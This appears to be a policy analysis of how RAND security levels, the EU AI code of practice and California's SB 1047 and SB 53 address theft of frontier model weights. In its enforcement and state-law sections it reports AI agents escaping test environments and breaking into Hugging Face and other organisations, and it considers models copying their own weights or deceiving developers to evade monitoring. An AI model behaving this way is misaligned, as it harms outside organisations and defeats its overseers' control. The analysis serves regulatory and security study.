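On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) instead places both below level 3.

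Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI. She said they could do much more and that the government should require them to. RAND thanked Neuberger, among other experts, for helping with the 2024 report.

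Anthropic disputed how the article described the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal's account includes no substantive answer from OpenAI. Reuters could not verify the story independently, and neither company immediately replied to its questions.

Anthropic's objection has some merit. At level 3, RAND's benchmark calls for hired attackers who receive employee credentials and can read the system's design and code. Reviewers without that access would have had trouble judging how many people can copy the weights, or whether two people really have to approve a change, so they could have rated the company too high as easily as too low.

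But Anthropic's own statements support this conclusion. As Faisal notes, the company said in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so by excluding sophisticated ones, Anthropic is not claiming to meet that level in full. It added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

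An essay from the same year, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also places frontier companies at roughly level 3. It notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. The evidence for "about level 3" therefore consists of anonymous accounts of outside reviews, the opinion of people who know the companies, and Anthropic's admissions. This is fairly convincing for Anthropic, but the public evidence is thinner for OpenAI because the reports come without a comparable statement from the company.

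EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies and not to their models. RAND originally defined a level more narrowly, as a property of a system that holds weights. A company could in principle keep one model at level 4 and the rest at level 2, and a single company rating would hide the difference. The reviewers seem to have thought that one rating could describe each company, which would make sense if a company's models share most of their defences.

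### Is a security level a measurement?

A rating of "just below level 3" is imprecise because RAND gave no rule for scoring a company that has most of a level's measures but lacks a few. The company might be missing one minor control or its entire insider threat programme. A company may also replace a listed measure with an equally effective one, and somebody then has to judge whether the replacement is as effective.

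The levels rest on expert opinion. RAND describes its scores as a rough average of what the experts said, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5, so the scale is least certain for the attackers that worry governments most. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

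The scoring method also understates some risks. A score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%, so an attack method that works 15% of the time counts as infeasible for that class of attacker. Five independent attempts at 15% would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.85⁵). RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the total risk and estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 routine operations a year, though not all against AI companies.

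Two of RAND's suggested limits conflict. For level 3, RAND proposes keeping the total yearly output of a system with access to the weights below 1% of their size, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. The same passage suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with up to 50 accounts, which could add up to 600 gigabytes a year. Both figures are only examples, but a company could cite either one and claim to follow the advice. Recommended vetting intervals also differ. At level 3, RAND would have a company screen people with access to weights every six months, whereas Thiergart and colleagues allow 13 months between screenings at level 5, with intensive monitoring in the meantime.

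An imprecise scale can still be useful. RAND argues that without a common reference, companies can reach very different ideas of what good security means, and outsiders cannot compare them. The December reports are an example. Anthropic disputed the assessment, but in its own August report it agrees with the main finding, that its defences are not built to stop a determined state. Readers could understand this without knowing whether the company had 95 or 105 of the measures up to level 3.

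### Can a fixed list stop a state?

A list of security measures counters known attacks, but a capable state may also use unknown ones. RAND assumes that some attack methods are unknown to its experts, because advanced attacks often go undiscovered for years and many never become public. Organisations with far more security experience than any AI company have suffered serious breaches, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. RAND also warns that a company that follows a list too closely may neglect weaknesses specific to its own systems.

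Attackers' abilities also change. The five classes describe an attacker by people, time and money, and the feasibility scores date from 2024. As AI tools get better at hacking, the same budget buys a stronger attack, so a company could keep every measure on its list and still be less safe than the year before.

To protect against unknown attacks, RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. An attacker with an even chance of breaking each of eight truly independent layers would get through all of them about once in 256 attempts. But layers that share an administrator are not independent, because a state could bypass them by recruiting that person. Personnel measures therefore matter even to a company with excellent technical defences. They are also the part of level 5 that the Task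 Force is least sure a private company can achieve.

Even level 5 is defined only as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some of their requirements depend on unsolved problems. For instance, outside data may contain hidden instructions or examples meant to corrupt a model, and there is no reliable way to detect them. A company could therefore meet every written requirement and still lose its weights. Protecting them from its own government would be even harder, because a government can send soldiers or police to the building. In the 2021 coup in Myanmar, armed soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country.

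Each measure still blocks some attacks and makes others harder, but a completed checklist is weak evidence of safety against a state. Attempts by the company to steal its own weights give better evidence. At level 4, RAND has the company run software inside the protected systems that keeps trying to copy itself out, while a team of people looks for routes the software would miss. Either may find a real hole, but if both fail, the company knows only that its testers did not find one with their limited time and money.

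## How does the EU code of practice attach security duties to a model?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has one short provision on securing frontier models. Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate" or mention staff. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions accidental leaks and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The practical detail is in the EU's code of practice, where about half of the listed security measures concern the whole organisation.

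### From the Act to the code

Systemic risk is, roughly, large-scale harm that the most advanced models make possible. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the code's safety and security chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the European Commission changed it.

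The European Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, so in practice the code's security chapter defines what counts as "adequate" for them. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duty and must show compliance in some other way.

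Each signatory decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable, so the code's security duties do not amount to model approval. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Poor security can therefore hold up a release, but initially only if the company itself judges its security inadequate.

### The attackers a company must plan for

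Commitment 6 contains the security duties. Signatories promise to adequately protect "their models and their physical infrastructure" throughout each model's life, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release stay acceptable.

Measure 6.1 requires each company to set a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The code's glossary makes this list a minimum. The glossary also describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This nearly matches RAND's description of the criminals that level 3 should stop, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars.

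The definition of insiders includes senior managers, leading researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that copy out their own weights. It also covers accidental leaks.

Under the code, a company's security goal has to cover states only if they count as "other expected threat actors", so a company could leave them out by arguing that it doesn't expect them. That argument would be hard to make for a frontier model, because the company must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities, and a model that is very good at hacking is an obvious target for an intelligence service. Still, the company writes the goal, and the code sets no minimum standard of protection against states.

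Anthropic, which has signed the code, may not meet the minimum that the code does set. Its August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its current safeguards. A spy who joins a company to steal from it is surely a sophisticated insider, and the glossary lists that person as an example. The code lets companies phase in their defences, which Anthropic could cite in reply, but the goal has to cover insiders from the start. The regulator therefore at least has grounds to ask Anthropic about the exclusion.

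### What became of level 3

The earlier third draft, from March 2025, used RAND's scale directly. It required signatories to meet at least RAND's level 3 goal or an equivalent, and to work towards higher levels. It also covered assets associated with the weights, including training code and algorithmic insights.

The final text does not name a security level. Its glossary still includes the level 3 attacker, and it still cites RAND's report as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures with. The associated assets appear only in the glossary's definition of weight theft, while the detailed measures protect "unreleased model parameters".

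The change has some merit, because RAND itself warned against treating its lists as a standard, and a company that must stop a certain attacker can choose better methods as they appear. But it also removed an easy way for outsiders to check compliance. In December 2026, the press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. If the code had named a minimum level, those reports would have been direct evidence about compliance. Under the final text, someone would first have to show that the companies' defences couldn't stop the attackers described in the glossary.

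Dropping the associated assets matters more for insider risk. Linwei Ding took documents about Google's chips and software, and almost none of the code's measures for guarding weights would apply to such documents. The narrower scope may be explained by Article 55, which refers only to the model and its physical infrastructure, although Recital 115 does mention algorithms.

The chairs give no reason for this change. They describe nine months of drafting, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts, and mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Much of the public argument was about other things. Civil-society groups objected that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights largely optional, and publishers and AI companies fought over copyright. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that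 Meta refused to sign the final code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta objected to the code as a whole, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it thought about guarding weights.

### The measures one by one

Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" defences that meet the Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix has 25 items, each with an objective and at least one way to achieve it. For example, one objective is to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the listed method is a secure internal register. A company may not drop the objective. It may replace the register with another method that achieves it, but it has to explain the substitution to the regulator.

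The table sorts the 25 items by what their text is about. Items marked "Model" are about weights, a running model or its training, and those marked "Organisation" are about networks, devices or staff in general.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Listed measure | Tied to |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Strong login rules and control of network access | Organisation |
| | Email filters against phishing | Organisation |
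| | Rules on USB sticks and other removable media | Organisation |
| | Regular software updates | Organisation |
| 4.2 Protecting weights | Register of all devices and places that hold weights | Model |
| | Control of devices that store weights, with alerts about copying to unmanaged devices | Model |
| | Encryption of weights in storage and transport | Model |
| | Decryption only for legitimate use, in temporary memory | Model |
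| | Secure hardware that shields weights during use | Model |
| | Limited entry to data centres and other sensitive sites, with inspections | Model |
| 4.3 Access to weights in use | Explicit permission for each person and program, checked at least every six months | Model |
| | Security review of software that can reach weights | Model |
| | Limits on what that software can send out | Model |
| | A limit on how many people have less restricted access | Model |
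| 4.4 Insider threats | Background checks on people who have, or could get, access to weights or to the systems that control access | Both |
| | Training to recognise and report insider threats | Organisation |
| | Sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments, around models | Model |
| | Checks of training data for tampering | Model |
| 4.5 Security assurance | Independent external security reviews | Organisation |
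| | Frequent mock attacks on networks and sites | Organisation |
| | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems | Organisation |
| | Periodic integrity tests of staff | Organisation |
| | Secure channels for outsiders to report security problems | Organisation |
| | Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | Organisation |
| | A security team that responds to alerts and breaches | Organisation |

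Twelve items concern models, twelve concern the organisation, and the background checks concern both. The split resembles the one in RAND's lists, where 51% of the measures count as organisation-wide under a generous test. The two counts use different tests, though, so they shouldn't be compared too closely.

Even the items marked "Model" usually refer to weights in general. The wording does not require a separate register for each model, and keeping one would be foolish because an engineer may store checkpoints of several models on the same machine. Limits on entry to a data centre likewise protect every model inside. The six-monthly check of permissions is easier to do separately for each model, because a company can review who has access to that model and remove people who have moved to another project.

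Intrusion detection is the broadest item. One covered model is enough to require it on "all networks and devices", including the marketing department's. In the example of the company with four models, the old model's neglected server still held a working password for the shared storage. Even if the duties to guard weights didn't apply to that server, the duties on intrusion detection, network access and software updates would.

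The code's staff measures are less extensive. Background checks cover employees and contractors who have or "might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights, and those with access to the systems that control it. This includes people who don't work on the model, such as an administrator of the login system, but RAND's level 3 goes further and calls for checks on every employee. The stated objective is to keep hostile people from getting hired. The code doesn't include the repeat screening that RAND recommends every six months, so the listed check would miss an engineer who joined honestly and ran into debt three years later.

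Integrity tests could catch some of these people. The code doesn't define them, but in other security work the tester typically stages an incident, such as offering a fake bribe or making an improper request for access, to see whether the employee reports it. These tests apply to staff in general and have little to do with any particular model. Integrity tests, training and background checks are all parts of an insider threat programme, but the appendix doesn't require a standing programme that combines them.

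The appendix covers suppliers even less. Contractors who can reach the weights need a background check, but no item covers the security of a vendor's own systems. The data-labelling contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission got in through a vendor's platform and never accessed the weights. Commitment 6 aims to prevent unauthorised access, so Anthropic could not ignore such a weakness, but the appendix gives little guidance on finding it.

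The code also calls for external security reviews to validate a company's defences, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate" and "as appropriate". A large developer with a good security team can therefore argue that it doesn't need them. This is a significant weakness because the company also sets its own goal and chooses its own substitutes.

### Where the model remains the unit

Measure 6.2 allows a company to phase in the stronger defences as its models become more capable. In its Safety and Security Framework, the company explains how it will do this. It divides each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and outlines the defences each tier requires. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This estimate is useful for security because some defences take years to build. However, the company defines the tiers itself,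 and the code doesn't specify how far in advance the defences must be in place.

Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. In the four-model company, this would sensibly exempt the old model. But the code doesn't specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. Suppose a company's model is weaker than the best downloadable model at writing and mathematics but stronger at designing viruses. It would be exempt if the comparison used an average score, but not if it used the ability to design viruses. Comparing the dangerous ability fits the code's purpose better, and the chapter requires companies to interpret its commitments in light of that purpose.

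For this comparison, the glossary treats each version of a model separately. Elsewhere, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. This broader definition counts a helpful-only copy in a research lab as part of the product's model, even though no customer will ever use it, whereas a narrower rule would leave it out.

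The duty lasts until the company securely deletes the weights or they become available for anyone to download. Taking a model off sale doesn't end it. The wording doesn't specify who has to publish the weights, so if a thief posted them online, the company's duty to guard that model would apparently end. This makes practical sense because there would be nothing left to protect, but the company would still have to deal with whatever let the thief in.

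Reporting follows the model too. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Measure 7.3 requires the report to set out:

- the Security Goal and all the security measures in place
- how those measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's
- why any substitute for a listed measure achieves the same objective.

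Under Measure 7.4, the company adds any available reports from outside security reviewers to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and the company may remove details that would help an attacker.

The AI Office normally gets access to the report by the day of release. Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report. That report must justify the company's decision to proceed but can leave out the detailed description of security, so the AI Office could have to wait until three weeks after release to see how the company protects the model.

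After release, a company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and uses of tools haven't changed. This exception makes sense for a rule about what models can do, but security can weaken while the model stays the same. If half of the security team resigned, for example, the model would be much easier to steal, but the exception would still apply. Another provision partly fills the gap by requiring an update whenever the company has reason to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. For that to help here, someone would have to recognize that the resignations affect the case made in the model's report.

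### Where the duties already cover the company

Measure 6.1 requires one Security Goal that takes account of the company's "models", in the plural. This is most naturally read as a single goal for the whole company, although a company may set a higher goal for its strongest model. The company then describes the goal in each Model Report.

A company doesn't have to write a new description of its security for every model. A Model Report may refer to information that the AI Office already has from another report. A company may also write a joint report on several models if readers could not understand the measures for one without reference to the others. Shared login systems, storage and administrators are a good reason to do so. A company could therefore describe its security once and refer to that description in reports on later models, much as it would under a company-wide duty.

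Unlike the Model Report, the Framework is a company-level document from the start. Signatories reassess it at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. One of the listed reasons is that security measures have become much less effective for at least one model. The resignations in the security team would be easier to handle under the Framework, because the company wouldn't need to start by identifying what had changed about a particular model.

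Commitment 8 goes furthest into how the company runs itself. It requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, direct management, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can meet this requirement by following an arrangement the code describes. A board committee oversees the work, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks these create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks. This executive may not also run research or products. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether the arrangement is working.

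These responsibilities include security, because the code treats security measures as a way to reduce systemic risk. Measure 8.2 also requires the company to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A security chief refused money to replace an old login system could cite this provision, even if the system serves ten models and nobody can say which one makes the replacement necessary.

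The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) treats the assignment of responsibilities as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. It interprets the text with the usual methods of EU law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers companies a checklist. The commitment doesn't mention a head of security or anyone in charge of insider risk, so a company could assign all four responsibilities to people who know a lot about dangerous model abilities but very little about detecting spies.

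Under Measure 8.3, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have good grounds to believe. Thieves and whistleblowers may both copy internal documents, so staff monitoring meant to catch insider theft can also catch whistleblowers, and the code leaves it to the company to tell them apart.

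A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a model, including theft of its weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include an analysis of the root cause. If the cause was an administrator's stolen password, that analysis will be about the company, even though the company must name the model involved on the form.

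### Who has signed

About 26 companies initially signed the code in August 2025, according to Euronews. The Commission now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties discussed here. Most of the other signatories don't build models near the frontier, so these duties would not currently affect them.

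Meta is the most important American developer that has not signed the code. Article 55 still applies to it, so it has to persuade the AI Office by other means that its security is adequate. No leading Chinese developer has signed either. If such a company publishes its model's weights, it has little left to guard afterwards, but the weights still need protection until then.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into line. Until then, a developer can have a covered model and a not-yet-covered one in the same storage account. The code's organisation-wide measures would protect both.

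### What the AI Office can enforce

For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

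The Commission adopted the procedural rules on July 20. According to Sorainen (2026), another law firm, they provide for access to models through online interfaces and, where necessary, source code, and for the appointment of independent experts. These powers are better suited to testing what a model can do than to inspecting the security around it. An expert can send a model thousands of questions without learning how many people could copy it. To oversee security, the AI Office has to rely mostly on documents and on its power to require changes.

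On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to make sure that developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. She said the main question was how they reduced the risk of humans or AI stealing a model. She didn't name the companies. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second, stricter request and then fine it.

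In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether the companies run models in environments the models can't escape.

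These requests relate to the code's broad idea of an insider, because a model that can leave its sandbox and break into another company might also be able to copy weights, perhaps its own. But the word "investigating" may overstate what has happened. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which covers the first round, notes that requests for information are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

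The AI Office's strongest powers apply to models. It can ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that companies can respond by saying they have shut down one model and now use another. He thought the more important question was how to prevent such incidents in future. His point applies especially to shared systems, because replacing a model does not fix a weak login system. The power to require corrective measures is more useful here, because the AI Office could tell the company to repair the login system.

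The AI Office may be limited more by its staff than by its legal powers. It has more than 140 employees, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The code's chairs had recommended 100 for that unit. Forty people can read the security sections of Model Reports from a dozen companies, but they would struggle to check them on site, and they also have to examine biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

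The AI Office also depends on companies to report their own failures. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

### Models that a company keeps for itself

The AI Act is largely a law about products, and many of its duties begin when a company places something on the EU market. A model that only the developer's own staff use fits badly into that scheme, even though its weights may be the company's most valuable.

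Lawyers disagree about how far the Act exempts models used only in-house. Weil, a law firm, reads the Act and the Commission's guidelines as generally excluding them. Recital 97 allows this only if the model is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. Otherwise, the law treats the model as on the market. Freshfields, another firm, lists some internal use among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market.

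Much then depends on what "essential" means. In the four-model company, the internal model helps researchers. The company would have trouble arguing that its public service could do without the model if the model also writes most of the service's code, but less trouble if the model only suggests experiments.

Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies should not assume the EU AI Act excludes models they keep in-house. She cites the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Pistillo (2025) gives four readings of Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, that would cover internal use in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He also tests objections to these readings, including the exemptions for scientific research and for development work before a model reaches the market. Constantin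 reports that lawyers have raised the research exemption against the AI Office's inquiries into the summer's incidents.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on providers of advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that has not yet been released.

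For a model that a signatory intends to sell, the code supports the Commission's reading. Its recitals count development before release as part of a model's life, and Commitment 6 covers that whole life. On this reading, the security duty would cover OpenAI's six months of internal use of GPT-4 and Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos Preview. But if a court decided that the Act doesn't cover the period before release, the Commission might be unable to fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise.

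Even on the Commission's view, the regulator may learn about the model's security late, because the detailed Model Report is due only around the time of release. The company-level Framework may arrive months earlier, while the model is still in training. A company must notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, then complete its Framework within four weeks, or at least two weeks before release if that is earlier. The AI Office gets access within five business days of the Framework's completion.

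The hardest case is a model that the company never intends to sell and that meets both of Recital 97's conditions, because the AI Office might have no right to a Model Report on it. Yet if the company sells any other covered model in the EU, it must already control network access, watch for intruders on every network and train its staff. Those measures also protect the internal model. A developer that sold nothing in the EU and kept its only frontier model in-house would have no product that created these duties.

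## How have American laws and bills written weight security into model rules?

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply once a developer starts to train a large enough model, so they also cover models the developer never sells. All three contain the same short clause on guarding weights. California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Two federal proposals came closer to a system of model approval, and a short-lived federal export rule put weights on the list of controlled goods.

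### SB 1047: security before training

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company also created a new covered model if it gave an existing one enough further training and spent more than $10 million doing so.

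Before training such a model, the developer had to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe changes to it. The protections also had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are well-funded attackers who break into an organisation and stay there.

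This trigger comes earlier than the one in the draft standard for level 5, which may depend on tests of a finished model. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before starting it, so before there were any weights to steal, the developer would know that the duty applied.

The duty extended to "derivatives" under the developer's control, which included plain copies of the model. But the definition was untidily drafted and listed copies with some further training only if that training cost more than $10 million. A helpful-only version that engineers had made for less might therefore not have been covered.

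The security clause did not mention insiders. Another paragraph required the developer to make senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors "working on a covered model" followed the company's safety and security protocol. The administrator of a shared login system doesn't obviously work on any one model. But the security clause would probably have covered that person anyway, because a company can't prevent unauthorised access to a model without protecting the administrator's account. In ordinary security usage, "administrative" protections include rules and training for staff.

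This was a condition on the model rather than an approval, because no official had to approve the model or the protocol. But before training, the developer had to publish a redacted protocol and send it to California's Attorney General, who could ask for the full version.

The later sections of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have added a yearly independent audit from 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's duties, which meant judging whether the protections were reasonable for that kind of model as well as whether the company had followed its own plan. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement explaining how they had verified compliance.

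A developer had 72 hours to report a theft of weights to the Attorney General if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe such as mass casualties. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat.

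The Attorney General could have sought those fines only if a violation had caused injury, damage to or theft of property, or an imminent threat to public safety. Weights are arguably property, so stealing them might have been enough even if nobody was hurt. If weaknesses were found before a theft, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order repairs, and the bill did not limit such an order to systems that served one model.

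It is hard to say how much protection "reasonable" would have meant. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. If the leading developers are all at or just below RAND's level 3, that comparison would not require any of them to go higher. But the reference to advanced persistent threats suggests a higher standard. A company that declared state hackers out of scope for its safeguards, as Anthropic did for some of them in August 2026, would have had trouble defending itself under this clause.

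In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. His objection had little to do with the issues above. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, he then convened the expert group whose work led to California's next attempt.

### What SB 53 asks for instead

Newsom signed the next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. The threshold is still 10²⁶ operations, but the main duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

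SB 53 requires such a company to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The seventh is how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties". SB 1047 covered insiders only by implication, but it would have required a company to have reasonable protections, while SB 53 requires it to describe its practices and follow them.

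A company can satisfy the clause with very modest practices. If one engineer copies the weights alone, a company that promised in its framework to have two people approve every copy has broken the law, while one that promised only "industry-standard access controls" may not have. The clause therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Another of the ten subjects, how the company incorporates national and international standards, weakens that incentive somewhat, because a company that names a standard in its framework has to follow it.

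In this clause, "unauthorised" depends on whom the company authorises, so a company that lets a thousand employees copy weights will have few unauthorised transfers. "Modification or transfer" also leaves out use alone. The contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's platform used the model but neither changed nor copied its weights, so the clause would not have covered their conduct. SB 1047 would have covered it, because that bill referred to "unauthorized access" and "misuse".

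The Act doesn't define "unreleased." The better reading is that the word describes the weights themselves, which stay secret when a company sells access to a model. The clause would then protect all four models in the earlier example, except the old one if its training stayed below the threshold. The word could instead refer to the weights of models that the company hasn't launched yet, which would leave out the models it sells online.

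SB 53 uses models mainly to determine which companies it covers. Anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model is a frontier developer, and one framework covers all of that developer's frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note on the state laws, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today and that analysts expect over 200 by 2030. A strict model-by-model scheme would require a security description for each of these, many covering the same login systems, while SB 53 would still require only one framework per developer.

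The Act also requires a large developer to publish a report each time it releases a model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and the "other steps" it took under the framework. A company could use the report to describe extra protection for a particularly dangerous model, but it isn't required to.

Outsiders will struggle to check any of this. SB 53 lets the company redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it describes what it removed as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. The exception is sensible, since a published list of defences would help attackers. But the law requires no audit, so the public sees a summary of practices and has to trust the company about the rest.

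SB 53 relies mainly on employees to reveal violations. It protects certain staff who tell the authorities that a developer has violated the Act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a developer's published framework promises two-person approval and a member of the safety team sees colleagues bypass it, that person could report it and might be the only one outside management who knows. The Attorney General enforces the Act. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

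### A theft that nobody has to report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois copied that condition but shortened the deadline to 72 hours.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would normally not have to report the theft under this provision. The duty would begin when someone used the copy to hurt people and the developer found out. By then the state could do little about the theft, and other developers would have lost months they could have spent looking for the same intruder. The developer might never learn that its model was involved, because the thief would have good reason to keep the theft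 secret.

Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid sending officials too many reports about minor intrusions. SB 1047 addressed that concern differently, by covering a theft only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under that test, a company would not have to report the theft of an old model but very likely would have to report the theft of a frontier model. The EU code calls for a report of weight theft within days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

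The three state laws have stricter reporting rules for deceptive models than for disloyal employees. They count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. A company may therefore have to tell the state if an AI agent deceives it to get past the monitoring around the weights, but it need not report an engineer who does the same and leaves with a copy if no one is injured.

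Developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This provision concerns risks from internal use rather than from someone else's use of a stolen copy, though a careful company might discuss a theft in its summary.

### New York arrives at the same clause

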